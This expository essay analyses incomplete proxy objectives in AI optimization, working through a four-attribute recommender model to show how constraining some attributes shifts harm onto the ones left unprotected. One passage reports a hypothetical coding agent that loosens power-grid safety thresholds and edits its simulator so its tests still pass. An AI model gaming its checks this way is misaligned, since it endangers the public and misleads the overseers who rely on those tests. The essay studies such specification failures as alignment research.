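# How protecting some attributes concentrates an optimizer's damage on the rest

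## What it means to protect some attributes and leave others open

An *optimizer* is a system that changes the world to raise a score. Designers have to write the score, and they almost never manage to include everything people care about. A recommender system, which decides what posts or videos a user sees next, might get a score based on clicks, though its users also want some variety and would rather not feel worse after an evening with it. AI safety researchers worry about what happens to the values left out of the score. When someone notices that one of these values is being damaged, the usual fix is to add a rule that protects that one. The rule's effect on the values that are still unprotected is less obvious.

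### A recommender with four attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a small model of the problem. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) have since examined and extended it. The original paper's example is a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality (meaningful interactions rather than idle clicks), content diversity and community well-being. Each of these four is an *attribute*, a measurable aspect of the world that people value. More of an attribute is always better, and overall value is the sum of the four levels.

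The *resource budget* is the limit that forces a trade-off between attributes. Here the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. An attribute at level 7 therefore uses 49 units of the budget, and one at level 5 uses 25.

The optimizer's goal is a *proxy objective*, which includes only some of the attributes in the full sum, in this case ad revenue and engagement quality. The choice depends on how hard each attribute is to measure. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money, and well-being is extremely hard. Neth calls this a subset proxy, to distinguish it from a proxy that covers every attribute in too simple a form, and from one that only correlates with what people want.

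The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, so diversity and well-being begin high. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares sum to 100, which uses the whole budget, and overall value is 16. From here the optimizer can raise revenue and engagement only by lowering the other two. At first this increases overall value, which reaches 20, the highest the budget allows, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy score keeps rising past that point, so the optimizer keeps going. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for an overall value of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, value also rises and then falls, and they prove that if such a process converges, every omitted attribute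 ends at its lowest possible value.

Using a budget means making the strong assumption that lowering any attribute always frees something the optimizer can use, and that once the budget is full, no attribute can rise unless another falls. In reality, a lot of damage frees nothing, and many things can be improved with almost no loss elsewhere, so the model describes the cases where people's values compete.

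### Where the pressure goes

Suppose the designers see diversity collapsing and add a constraint that keeps it at 7. Diversity is now a *protected attribute*, meaning an omitted attribute that a constraint holds at its starting level. Well-being is an *unprotected attribute*, meaning it is neither in the objective nor held by a constraint. The number of unprotected attributes, *n*, has fallen from two to one. Each unit of budget the optimizer frees still raises the objective, but it can now take that budget only from well-being.

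Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Constraining one of those variables protects it but leaves the others exposed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about learning systems, concludes more generally that optimization pressure can exploit every available degree of freedom, including bugs in a physics engine.

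This problem is easy to confuse with a similar one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes designers who penalize a bad behaviour and get a very similar behaviour that evades the penalty. For example, a happiness-maximizing AI that is forbidden to administer heroin is likely to choose another drug with much the same effect. The penalty there doesn't prevent the harm it was meant to prevent, whereas the recommender's patch keeps diversity at 7 as intended and the damage appears in a different attribute.

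The damage may also be harder to see, because designers can only constrain what they can measure. In this example, they will probably protect diversity, and any pressure that shifts will fall on well-being, whose decline they are least able to detect.

Protecting every attribute would remove the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the optimizer leaves all omitted attributes unchanged, any gain on a suitably built proxy is a gain in real value. They also say this is difficult to require, because the set of attributes is presumably large and unknown. Most designers will protect some attributes and miss others.

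### Holding an attribute and rewarding it

"Protect" can mean two things. The designers can hold diversity at 7, so that the optimizer can't lower it no matter how much revenue that would add. Or they can add diversity to the reward, so that the optimizer loses points when diversity falls but may still let it fall if the added revenue is worth more points.

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, compares weighting a service requirement with enforcing it. One version puts the requirement in the reward with a fixed weight of 0.6, alongside two other terms weighted 0.2 each. Another uses a model to predict which actions will meet the requirement, then moves the controller's chosen action into that set before carrying it out. This correction can be no better than the model's predictions. A third version,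 between these two, raises the requirement's weight during training for as long as the average violation stays above a threshold. The protection is weaker than it may look, because it constrains only the average and individual steps can still violate the requirement.

A large enough penalty can sometimes have the same effect as a constraint. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that a smooth penalty, such as a squared one, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Certain penalties with a sharp corner can match it at a finite coefficient, under extra conditions. Large coefficients also make training noisier and can make the system overcautious.

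Including an attribute in the reward at an ordinary weight is not enough to protect it, because the optimizer may still sacrifice it completely. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a restaurant and is trained to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on each. Using better ingredients means serving fewer meals. Under some weightings that reward increases in both attributes, the best available plan serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. The example proves that such weightings exist, but not how often training would produce one.

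Holding an attribute to a strict limit isn't always the better choice. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, but concedes that a penalty suits a quantity people want to discourage or trade off, where the problem doesn't warrant a strict limit. It adds that a system that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data.

Holding an attribute at its starting level affects the remaining attributes differently from adding it to the reward. The optimizer gains nothing by raising a held attribute further, but it does gain by raising a rewarded one, so it can shift resources there. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) derives a related shift of effort away from whatever nobody evaluates. In this report, "protected" therefore means held, and an attribute added to the reward counts as part of the proxy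 objective.

### Three questions about the harm

"Does protecting diversity make things worse?" runs together three questions:

1. Does the harm on each remaining unprotected attribute grow?
2. Does total harm grow?
3. Does the worst-hit attribute end up worse off than the worst-hit attribute did before?

*Per-attribute harm* is the harm to one unprotected attribute. *Total harm* is the sum of the harm to all attributes, where protected attributes contribute zero. Gains in revenue and engagement are counted separately.

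An optimizer that stops once revenue and engagement reach 5 each needs 48 units of budget beyond the 2 it started with. With nothing protected, suppose it draws evenly on diversity and well-being, so both fall from 7 to 5. If diversity is instead held at 7, all 48 units come out of well-being, which falls from 7 to 1. Protecting diversity therefore raises the harm to well-being from 2 to 6, the total harm from 4 to 6, and the largest loss to any single attribute from 2 to 6. Overall value still rises from 16 to 18, but without the constraint it would have reached 20.

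The even split is an assumption. Diversity and well-being are interchangeable to the proxy score, so the optimizer might have taken everything from well-being at the start, in which case protecting diversity would have changed nothing.

Protecting one attribute can also increase the harm to another while reducing the total. Suppose that without protection, diversity loses 6 and well-being loses 1, and that once the designers protect diversity, it loses nothing and well-being loses 3. The harm to well-being has tripled, but total harm has dropped from 7 to 3, and the largest loss to any attribute has dropped from 6 to 3. Whether the constraint counts as a success therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

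### What makes the optimizer stop

The *amount taken* is how much of the resource the optimizer takes from the unprotected attributes. It is written *x* for each attribute, *X* for the total, and *R* for the total when it is fixed in advance. In the 48-unit example, *R* is 48, and *x* rises from 24 to 48 when the designers protect diversity. The *displacement share* is the fraction of the amount once taken from a newly protected attribute that the optimizer now takes from the others. In the example it is 1, because all 24 units that used to come from diversity now come from well-being.

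A displacement share of 1 is a consequence of how that optimizer stops. Other optimizers stop for other reasons.

- A *floor* is the lowest value an attribute can reach, and *headroom*, *H*, is the distance from its starting value to that floor. With a floor of zero, well-being has a headroom of 7. An optimizer that only stops at floors takes all of it whether or not anyone protects diversity.
- A filled requirement stops an optimizer that needs a certain amount and has no use for more, like the one that wanted 48 units. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, another Alignment Forum piece, makes a related point about Russell's remark: variables going to extremes is less obvious when the objective only asks for plausible values.
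- Rising cost stops an optimizer when the next unit is no longer worth taking. Each further cut to well-being might drive off more users than the last, until the lost clicks outweigh the freed space.
- A limit on movement stops the optimizer after a certain amount of change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a version in which people revise the proxy at regular intervals and the optimizer can move only a short way in between.

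The table shows what happens to the recommender in each case. The rising-cost row assumes that the optimizer, unable to reduce diversity, lowers well-being to 4 before further reductions stop being worthwhile. The last row assumes a rule that no attribute may fall by more than 2.

| What stops the optimizer | Final well-being, before and after protecting diversity | Total harm, before and after | Displacement share |
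|---|---|---|---|
| Floor at zero | 0, then 0 | 14, then 7 | 0 |
| Requirement of 48 units | 5, then 1 | 4, then 6 | 1 |
| Rising cost | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | 3/8 |
| Limit on movement | 5, then 5 | 4, then 2 | 0 |

The same constraint in the same model halves total harm in one row and raises it by half in another. The result in the last row depends on what the limit applies to. If it capped the overall distance moved instead of the fall in each attribute, the allowance no longer used for diversity could go to well-being, and the share would not be zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about AI training and prompt-writing, that when designers cap how far behaviour drifts, the number of updates, or the number of edits to a prompt, the guarantee covers only the quantity they cap.

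### How damage adds up

Knowing how much the optimizer takes from well-being does not yet settle how much harm that does. The *damage curve* is the function *d(x)* that gives the harm done when the optimizer takes *x* from one attribute. In the recommender, where well-being starts at 7 and uses the square of its level, the curve is

$$d(x) = 7 - \sqrt{49 - x}.$$

Taking 24 units from an attribute does 2 points of harm, and taking 48 does 6, so the second 24 units do twice as much harm as the first. Because each additional unit taken from the same attribute tends to do more harm, total harm rose from 4 to 6 when all 48 units had to come from one attribute instead of 24 from each of two.

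If harm rises in a straight line, so that 24 units do 2 points of harm and 48 do 4, moving the whole burden onto well-being would leave total harm at 4. Well-being would suffer 2 more points of harm and diversity 2 fewer. Some damage flattens out, as it might with trust if the first betrayal does most of the harm and later ones add little. If 24 units do 2 points of harm and 48 do 3, protecting diversity raises the harm to well-being from 2 to 3 but lowers the total from 4 to 3, even though the optimizer takes as much as before.

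## When every unprotected attribute is driven to its lowest value

If an optimizer lowers every unprotected attribute to its minimum, protecting one attribute can't make the others end up any worse, though it can make them worse along the way. This case matters because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorems describe it.

### The model in full

A state of the world is a list of *L* attribute levels, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. Each attribute *i* has a floor $b_i$, and the state must satisfy $C(s) \le 0$. The cost function $C(s)$ and the overall value $U(s)$ are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. In the recommender, *U* is the sum of the four levels and *C* is the sum of their squares minus 100.

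The proxy objective depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those. The optimizer moves along a continuous path of feasible states, and the proxy score on that path approaches the highest feasible score, or grows without limit if there is no highest score.

The model leaves everything else about the optimizer open, including its learning algorithm, its speed and the order in which it lowers the omitted attributes. The theorems hold for any path that fits the description, but they only cover where the path ends.

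### Why no omitted attribute stays above its floor

Theorem 1 formalizes the earlier result about omitted attributes. If the path converges to some state $s^*$, then $s^*_k = b_k$ for every omitted attribute *k*.

The proof is a swap. Suppose an omitted attribute *k* ended above its floor. Lower it by a small amount ε. Because *C* is strictly increasing, this frees some budget, and because *C* is continuous, the freed budget is enough to raise some proxy attribute *j* by a small amount δ. The new state is

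$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j,$$

where $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of attributes *k* and *j*. The proxy score doesn't depend on *k* and it increases with *j*, so $s'$ scores higher than $s^*$. But the score along the path approaches the highest score available, and since the proxy is continuous, $s^*$ must have that score. This is a contradiction, so *k* can't have ended above its floor.

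Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. Suppose the recommender had started with revenue, engagement and diversity at 1 and well-being at about 9.8, for an overall value of about 12.8. Optimizing revenue and engagement would still end at an overall value of 14.1, which is higher than this starting value.

### How low overall value can go

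Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the final state must be bad. For every level of value *u*, however low, it requires the set of states that satisfy the budget and have a value of at least *u* to be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. No attribute can therefore go to plus or minus infinity while the state stays within budget and keeps a value of at least *u*.

If this holds for every *u*, for any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute *k*, there is a threshold *B* such that optimization ends with a value of *u* or less whenever the floor of *k* is below *B*. Conversely, if the set is unbounded for some *u*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy and a path on which the proxy score rises as far as it can while value keeps returning to *u* or above.

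The proof of the first direction uses the same swap. The set of states worth at least *u* is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor of *k* is low enough, lowering *k* slightly from that state frees budget to raise a proxy attribute, which gives a new state with a higher proxy score than any state worth at least *u*. The optimizer's score approaches the highest score available, so it eventually passes the best score in the set. From then on, the optimizer's state is always worth less than *u*.

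Because the swap only ever lowers *k*, a single omitted attribute with a low enough floor is sufficient, even if the floors of the others do little damage. The low floor is easy to overlook. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an early supplement to the paper, describes compactness as the key criterion, and the later text lists the floor as a second one.

In a small invented example, holding each of two attributes at level *s* costs $e^s + s$, and the total cost can be at most 2. Both attributes start at 0, for a total cost of exactly 2, and no feasible state has a higher sum. The optimizer then maximizes only the first attribute.

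| Floor of the omitted attribute | Final level of the proxy attribute | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.3 | −7.7 |
| −100 | 4.6 | −95.4 |
| −1,000 | 6.9 | −993.1 |

Each time the floor drops by a factor of ten, the proxy attribute gains only about 2.3. The optimizer still makes the trade because its objective includes the gain but not the loss.

If the constraint is instead that the two attributes sum to at most 0, the optimizer can trade one for the other at a constant one-to-one rate. The first can rise to 1,000 while the second falls to −1,000, and the sum stays at 0. The set of states worth at least 0 is then an unbounded line, so the compactness condition fails and disaster is no longer guaranteed.

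What separates the two examples is whether trades get worse as they go on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with the *sensitivity* of an attribute,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the value gained by spending one more unit of budget on attribute *i*. In the recommender it equals $1/(2s_i)$, so a unit of budget adds about 0.5 to an attribute at level 1 and about 0.07 to one at level 7. Their Proposition 1 gives a sufficient condition for compactness with three parts. Sensitivity must never rise as an attribute rises, and must shrink towards zero. *U* and *C* must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. And the cost of raising an attribute must never fall below some fixed positive rate. The exponential example meets all of these requirements.

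The recommender fits Theorem 2 less neatly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the theorem's conditions, but the sum of squares increases only while the levels are positive. Diversity at −3 would use 9 units of the budget, the same as diversity at 3, so pushing it below zero would use budget instead of freeing it. Setting the floor at zero keeps the example within the model's assumptions. It also means the recommender's overall value can't fall arbitrarily low, and the worst result of optimizing any part of it is 10.

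### What one more constraint does at the limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimizer that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and one that changes all of them. They don't work out what happens when an optimizer changes only some of them, but this follows from Theorem 1.

Holding some of the omitted attributes at their starting levels makes those levels constants in the cost function and leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. The cost function is still continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes that can change, and the starting state is still feasible, so Theorem 1 applies again. If the path converges, every attribute that is still unprotected ends at its lowest value.

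When value is the sum of the levels, an unprotected attribute loses its whole headroom, however many other attributes the designers protect. Protecting one more attribute therefore lowers total harm by that attribute's headroom and doesn't change the harm to the remaining ones, so the displacement share is zero. If every attribute has headroom *H*, total harm is *nH* and each constraint lowers it by *H*, but the largest loss to any single attribute stays at *H* until the designers protect the last one.

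To put numbers on this, start all four of the recommender's attributes at 5, where overall value is at its maximum of 20, and let the proxy contain only ad revenue. If the designers hold *h* of the other three attributes at 5, those use 25*h* units of budget and revenue gets the rest, so overall value ends at

$$\sqrt{100 - 25h} + 5h.$$

The results below are worked out from this formula and don't appear in the paper.

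| Attributes held at 5 | Final revenue | Harm to each unprotected attribute | Total harm | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 5 | 10 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 5 | 5 | 17.1 |
| 3 | 5 | none left | 0 | 20 |

The first constraint reduces revenue by 1.3 points, the second by 1.6, and the third by 2.1. Each prevents 5 points of harm, so each is a good trade.

Adding attributes to the proxy works slightly better here than holding them. An optimizer that maximizes the plain sum of one, two, three or all four attributes ends with an overall value of 10, 14.1, 17.3 or 20. With two attributes in the proxy, it splits the budget equally and both end at 7.1, whereas under the constraint one ends at 8.7 and the other at 5. The equal split gives a higher total because the budget limits the sum of the squared levels.

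The advantage depends on the proxy giving the attributes the right weights. If revenue counts ten times as much as engagement, revenue ends at about 9.95 and engagement at about 1.0, for an overall value of 10.9, and holding engagement at 5 would have been better. More generally, a proxy can include every attribute and still lead to a low value. The frontier is the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that when the feasible states are bounded, optimizing some proxy that increases in every attribute must bring value to a given level or below if and only if some state on the frontier has a value that low. The recommender's frontier includes the state with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero, so some proxy that rewards all four attributes still ends with an overall value of 10, the same as rewarding revenue alone.

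In a model that meets the conditions of Theorem 2, a long list of constraints may prevent very little harm. Suppose the exponential example had fifty more omitted attributes, each held at 0, and just enough extra budget to keep them there. The optimizer would face the same choice as before, and if the one unprotected attribute had a floor of −100, overall value would still end at −95.4. Each constraint prevents harm to the attribute it covers, but almost all of the total harm may come from an attribute that nobody thought to protect.

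### Concentration before the limit

The result above compares final states, which have different proxy scores. Revenue ends at 10 with nothing held, but can't go above 7.1 with two attributes held. Comparing the same systems at the same revenue gives a different answer.

Suppose revenue has reached 7 in each case. This requires 24 units of budget beyond the 25 that revenue started with, and the optimizer must take them from the unprotected attributes. If it draws evenly, it takes 8 units from each of three unprotected attributes, 12 from each of two, or all 24 from a single one.

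| Attributes held at 5 | Harm to each unprotected attribute when revenue is 7 | Total harm when revenue is 7 | Total harm at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5 |

At a revenue of 7, each added constraint increases both the harm to the remaining attributes and the total harm. Once every unprotected attribute is at its lowest value, each added constraint reduces the total harm. If two attributes are protected, the last one is already close to its lowest value at a revenue of 7, while most of the damage is still to come if none are protected.

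Anyone testing a system for this effect therefore needs to know how far the optimization has gone. Stopping both versions at the same score can show that protecting diversity hurts well-being, but if the same two versions run longer, well-being ends up at zero in both. Stopping both after the same amount of training is a different comparison, because the constrained version has fewer places to take budget from and so might progress more slowly and have taken less by then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can't settle this, since it doesn't specify the optimizer's speed. An optimizer with a fixed requirement may never reach the limit.

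### Objections to the assumptions

Four reviewers assessed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's submission to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. None reported an error in the proofs, and most of their criticism concerned the assumptions.

One reviewer thought that the strict-increase assumptions were "doing a lot of work". In the reviewer's restatement of Theorem 1, if moving in one direction always increases what the agent can gain in other directions, an optimal agent moves as far as possible in that direction. Put that way, the conclusion is close to the premise. The criticism is fair, and it also shows where the theorem stops applying. If lowering diversity frees no budget, the agent can't use it to gain elsewhere, and Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect diversity to fall. The reviewer also objected to the assumption that value and cost are sums of separate terms, but this matters less here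 because only Proposition 1 needs that assumption.

Another reviewer asked why anyone should model people this way when other models of human choice already exist, and called it unjustified to assume that value always rises with every attribute. Economists routinely make this assumption, but it leaves out cases that matter. For example, a feed can be too diverse for its users. Reducing its diversity would at first help them, but the model would count this as harm.

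A third objection was that the model implicitly assumes an AI with general abilities, whereas engineers build systems for particular tasks and test the objective before they rely on it. The point about generality seems weak, because systems have become much more general since 2020 and because a recommender doesn't need general abilities to reduce content diversity. The point about testing is stronger, because Theorems 1 and 2 describe an optimizer that runs on a fixed objective with no time limit, and engineers who check their systems will often step in well before any attribute reaches its lowest value.

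The objection most relevant to protection is about holding attributes constant. The reviewer's example is a growing tree whose height isn't in the objective. An agent required to keep the height constant would have to keep cutting the tree. Requiring only that an attribute not fall below its starting level would let the tree grow, but a similar problem appears when an attribute is declining for outside reasons. If users were losing interest in varied content anyway, a recommender required to keep diversity at 7 would have to spend budget to maintain it, and that budget might come from well-being. The simple model leaves out this problem because its attributes change only when the optimizer changes them. After the authors replied, the reviewer wrote that the reply had not really addressed these comments.

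The meta-reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper acknowledged the doubts about whether it applied to the real world but concluded that its technical contribution outweighed them, partly because it formalized "accepted lore".

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that describe how a flawed objective might lead to catastrophe, but comment that it "remains unclear whether those scenarios are easily avoidable". Avoiding the bad outcome can look easy in the attribute model, because the recommender has three omitted attributes and three constraints remove all the harm.

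Their own model doesn't use a list of attributes. It has a very large set of possible outcomes, each with its own value to people, and asks how much information about those values a proxy must contain to be safe. They prove a lower bound on that information, in bits:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, q).$$

Here *v* is the lowest expected value that counts as safe, and *q* is slightly above the value people would get if the AI optimized an objective unrelated to their wishes. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the AI might face, that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome. When *p* is tiny, the designer has to identify an enormous number of safe outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable. With illustrative values of 0.5 for *v*, 0.01 for *q* and one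 in a million for *p*, the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any single failure like these once they know about it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

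Their bound also relies on a strong assumption: the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar blackout. They extend the result to outcomes that come in known groups of equal value, but the groups must still be independent. People's values are surely more regular than that, and a constraint on one attribute, such as a minimum safety margin for the whole grid, can rule out a vast number of bad outcomes at once. How much a short list of constraints can protect therefore depends on how much of what people care about a few measurable attributes can capture, which cannot be determined from either model.

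## When the optimizer needs a fixed amount of the resource

Some optimizers have a quota, such as a recommender that must bring in a certain amount of revenue each month, with no benefit from exceeding it. Unlike the optimizer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, an optimizer with a quota often stops before it pushes the attributes to their floors. The other attributes can therefore fall further when the designers protect one, which makes this the case where protection is most likely to concentrate harm.

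### Constraints that only concentrate

Suppose the optimizer must obtain *R* units of the resource and takes them evenly from *n* unprotected attributes, each of which can give up at most *H*. For now, let each unit taken do one unit of harm, so that the amount taken, the harm and the headroom are all on one scale. Then

$$\text{loss to each} = \min\!\left(\frac{R}{n},\, H\right), \qquad \text{total taken} = \min(R,\, nH).$$

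The table applies these two formulas to a requirement of 12 units and a headroom of 4. Its figures don't come from a published source.

| Unprotected attributes, *n* | Loss to each | Total taken | Shortfall in the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Nine constraints reduce the number of unprotected attributes from twelve to three, but none of them reduces total harm. Together they quadruple the loss to each attribute that is still unprotected, and the displacement share is 1 throughout.

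The turning point is at *n* = *R*/*H*, which here is 3. Below that, the unprotected attributes can't supply the required 12 units, so the optimizer takes all they have, and each further constraint prevents 4 units of harm with a displacement share of zero. If *R*/*H* isn't a whole number, the constraint that moves *n* past it displaces only part of the harm. With a requirement of 10, for example, three unprotected attributes lose about 3.3 units each. Protecting one leaves two that can supply only 8, so the optimizer takes about 1.3 more units from those two, which is a displacement share of 0.4.

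A designer who judged each constraint by the total harm it prevented would probably give up during the first nine, even though the last three prevent far less without them. Watching the other attributes for side effects might not help much either, at least early on. Protecting one of *n* unprotected attributes adds *R*/(*n*(*n* − 1)) to the loss of each remaining one. This increase is only 0.09 when the designers protect the first of twelve attributes, but it is 1 when they go from four unprotected attributes to three.

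The last column of the table matters because, in this model, every unit of harm that a constraint prevents is a unit the optimizer fails to get. Protection therefore reduces total harm only by making the optimizer miss its quota. If the company insists on the revenue, the designers must leave at least three attributes unprotected, and protecting any of the others only redistributes the harm. Lowering the quota reduces total harm however many attributes are unprotected, as long as the new quota is below what the optimizer could get from them. With six unprotected attributes, cutting the quota from 12 to 9 prevents 3 units of harm, while protecting three of the six prevents none.

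### How the damage curve changes the total

So far each unit taken has done the same harm. With a general damage curve *d*, and ignoring floors, each of the *n* attributes loses *x* = *R*/*n*, and total harm is

$$n\, d\!\left(\frac{R}{n}\right) = R\,\frac{d(x)}{x}.$$

The fraction *d*(*x*)/*x* is the average harm per unit taken. Since *R* is fixed, total harm rises or falls with this average. Protecting attributes makes *x* larger, so its effect on total harm depends on whether taking more from a single attribute does more or less harm per unit.

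A curve is *convex* if it never lies above the straight line between two of its points, so that each extra unit does at least as much harm as the one before. A *concave* curve never lies below that line, and each extra unit does at most as much harm as the one before. For a convex curve with *d*(0) = 0, the average harm per unit can't fall as *x* grows. To prove this, take two amounts with 0 < *x* < *y*. The smaller one is a weighted average of *y* and 0, with weight *x*/*y* on *y*, so convexity gives

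$$d(x) \le \frac{x}{y}\,d(y) + \left(1 - \frac{x}{y}\right) d(0) = \frac{x}{y}\,d(y).$$

Dividing by *x* gives *d*(*x*)/*x* ≤ *d*(*y*)/*y*, so total harm rises or stays the same as *n* falls. For a concave curve the inequality reverses, and total harm falls or stays the same. A straight line through zero is both convex and concave, so total harm doesn't change.

The next table applies three curves to a requirement of 12 units. These figures are again direct calculations from the formula.

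| *n* | Taken from each | Total harm if *d* = *x*² | Total harm if *d* = *x* | Total harm if *d* = √*x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 144 | 12 | 3.5 |

All three curves start from the same total harm, but by the last row the largest total is about forty times the smallest. In every column, the harm to each exposed attribute grows as *n* falls. Under the square root, it rises from 1 to 3.5 even though the total drops from 12 to 3.5. We can therefore safely predict that harm will concentrate on the remaining attributes when an optimizer meets a fixed quota by taking evenly from them. Whether total harm also rises depends on the curve.

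The recommender's own curve is convex, which accounts for the earlier rise in its total harm from 4 to 6.

The condition *d*(0) = 0 is easy to meet, because an untouched attribute suffers no harm. But the curve must also be convex all the way down to zero, and it isn't if the first intrusion does a fixed amount of damage, however small the intrusion. Suppose each attribute the optimizer touches suffers 4 points of harm immediately and *x*² on top. With *R* = 12, total harm is 60 for twelve unprotected attributes, 48 for six, 60 for three and 148 for one. The first six constraints reduce the total because they spare six attributes the initial damage. Further constraints increase it because the squared term then rises by more than the initial damage falls.

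### When the optimizer takes unequal amounts

A real optimizer may take far more from one attribute than from another, though an even split is convenient to assume. Mathematicians use a relation called *majorization* to compare how uneven distributions are. Arnold's *Majorization* (2007) surveys its uses, from sports rankings to the apportionment of parliamentary seats.

We can list the amounts taken from each attribute from smallest to largest, with a zero for each protected one. One list majorizes another if both have the same total and, for every *k*, the *k* smallest entries of the first add up to no more than the *k* smallest entries of the second. Roughly, the first list is more spread out. With 12 units and three attributes, (0, 0, 12) majorizes (0, 6, 6), which majorizes (4, 4, 4).

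A function is *Schur-convex* if replacing a list with one that majorizes it never lowers the function's value. The simplest example Arnold gives is a sum that applies the same convex function to every entry. Total harm has this form when every attribute has the same convex damage curve. For *d* = *x*², the three lists above give total harms of 144, 72 and 48, and a concave curve would reverse their order.

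This strengthens the earlier result. Every list with the same total majorizes the even split. So if the optimizer starts from an even split and the curve is convex, protecting an attribute can't reduce total harm, whether the optimizer spreads the displaced amount evenly or moves it all to one attribute.

An uneven start is less predictable. Suppose the optimizer takes 10 units from one attribute and 1 from each of two others. The designers protect the worst-hit attribute, and the optimizer now takes 6 from each of the other two. Neither (1, 1, 10) nor (0, 6, 6) majorizes the other, so knowing that the curve is convex isn't enough to say what happens to the total:

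- With *d* = *x*², total harm falls from 102 to 72, because the constraint has broken up a heavy concentration.
- If the first unit taken from an attribute is harmless and each later unit does one point of harm, total harm rises from 9 to 10. The two lightly used attributes no longer stay within the harmless range.

So a constraint can reduce concentration as well as increase it. The convex result still holds for an uneven start if every displaced unit goes to an attribute that was already losing at least as much as the newly protected one. Each such shift takes from the smaller entry and adds to the larger. Arnold describes the same kind of shift when seats move from small parties to large ones, and compares it to a reverse Robin Hood transfer. Protecting one of the attributes losing only 1 unit meets the condition. If its unit goes to the worst-hit attribute, the list becomes (0, 1, 11)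 and the sum of squares rises from 102 to 122.

All of this assumes that every attribute has the same damage curve. When people value attributes unequally, moving a burden onto one they care less about can reduce total harm even if every curve is convex.

### Harms that speed up and harms that level off

Thresholds are the most common reason that harm speeds up. A system absorbs small losses until it has no slack left, and then a little more loss does serious damage. In *Respect the Unstable* (2003), the published version of a 1989 lecture, the control engineer Gunter Stein describes simulations of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that no pilot could keep steady for long without automatic help. The aircraft responds in proportion to small commands. With larger commands, the control surfaces reach their maximum speed, and from there "very little additional command"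 makes the aircraft diverge. Stein connects the same weakness with the 1989 crash of a Saab JAS-39 prototype, though he had only media reports to go on because the investigation had not yet published final conclusions.

Collapse isn't convex throughout, though, because taking more from an attribute that has already collapsed does little further harm. Suppose an attribute suffers nothing until the optimizer takes 5 units from it, then suffers 10 points of harm and no more after that. With *R* = 12, total harm stays at zero as protection reduces the number of unprotected attributes from twelve to three. Protecting one more leaves two, so the optimizer takes 6 from each, both collapse, and total harm rises to 20. Protecting another leaves only one to collapse, and total harm falls to 10.

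Other harms grow more slowly with each added unit, right from the start. Arnold describes a model of disease transmission in which one healthy person makes a fixed number of contacts with carriers, who differ in how likely they are to pass the disease on. The person can choose one carrier at random and make every contact with that carrier, or choose a carrier at random for each contact. Staying with one carrier always gives at least as good a chance of escaping infection.

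To see why, suppose a single contact is safe with probability 0.9 for one carrier and 0.5 for another. A person who picks one of them at random and has four contacts with that carrier has a 36% chance of escaping infection, compared with 24% if they pick at random before each contact. The first contact with the chosen carrier adds 30 percentage points to the risk of infection, and the next three add about 17, 10 and 7. Later contacts add less because a person who picked the more dangerous carrier has often been infected already. Majorization applies here even though the overall risk isn't a sum of separate harms.

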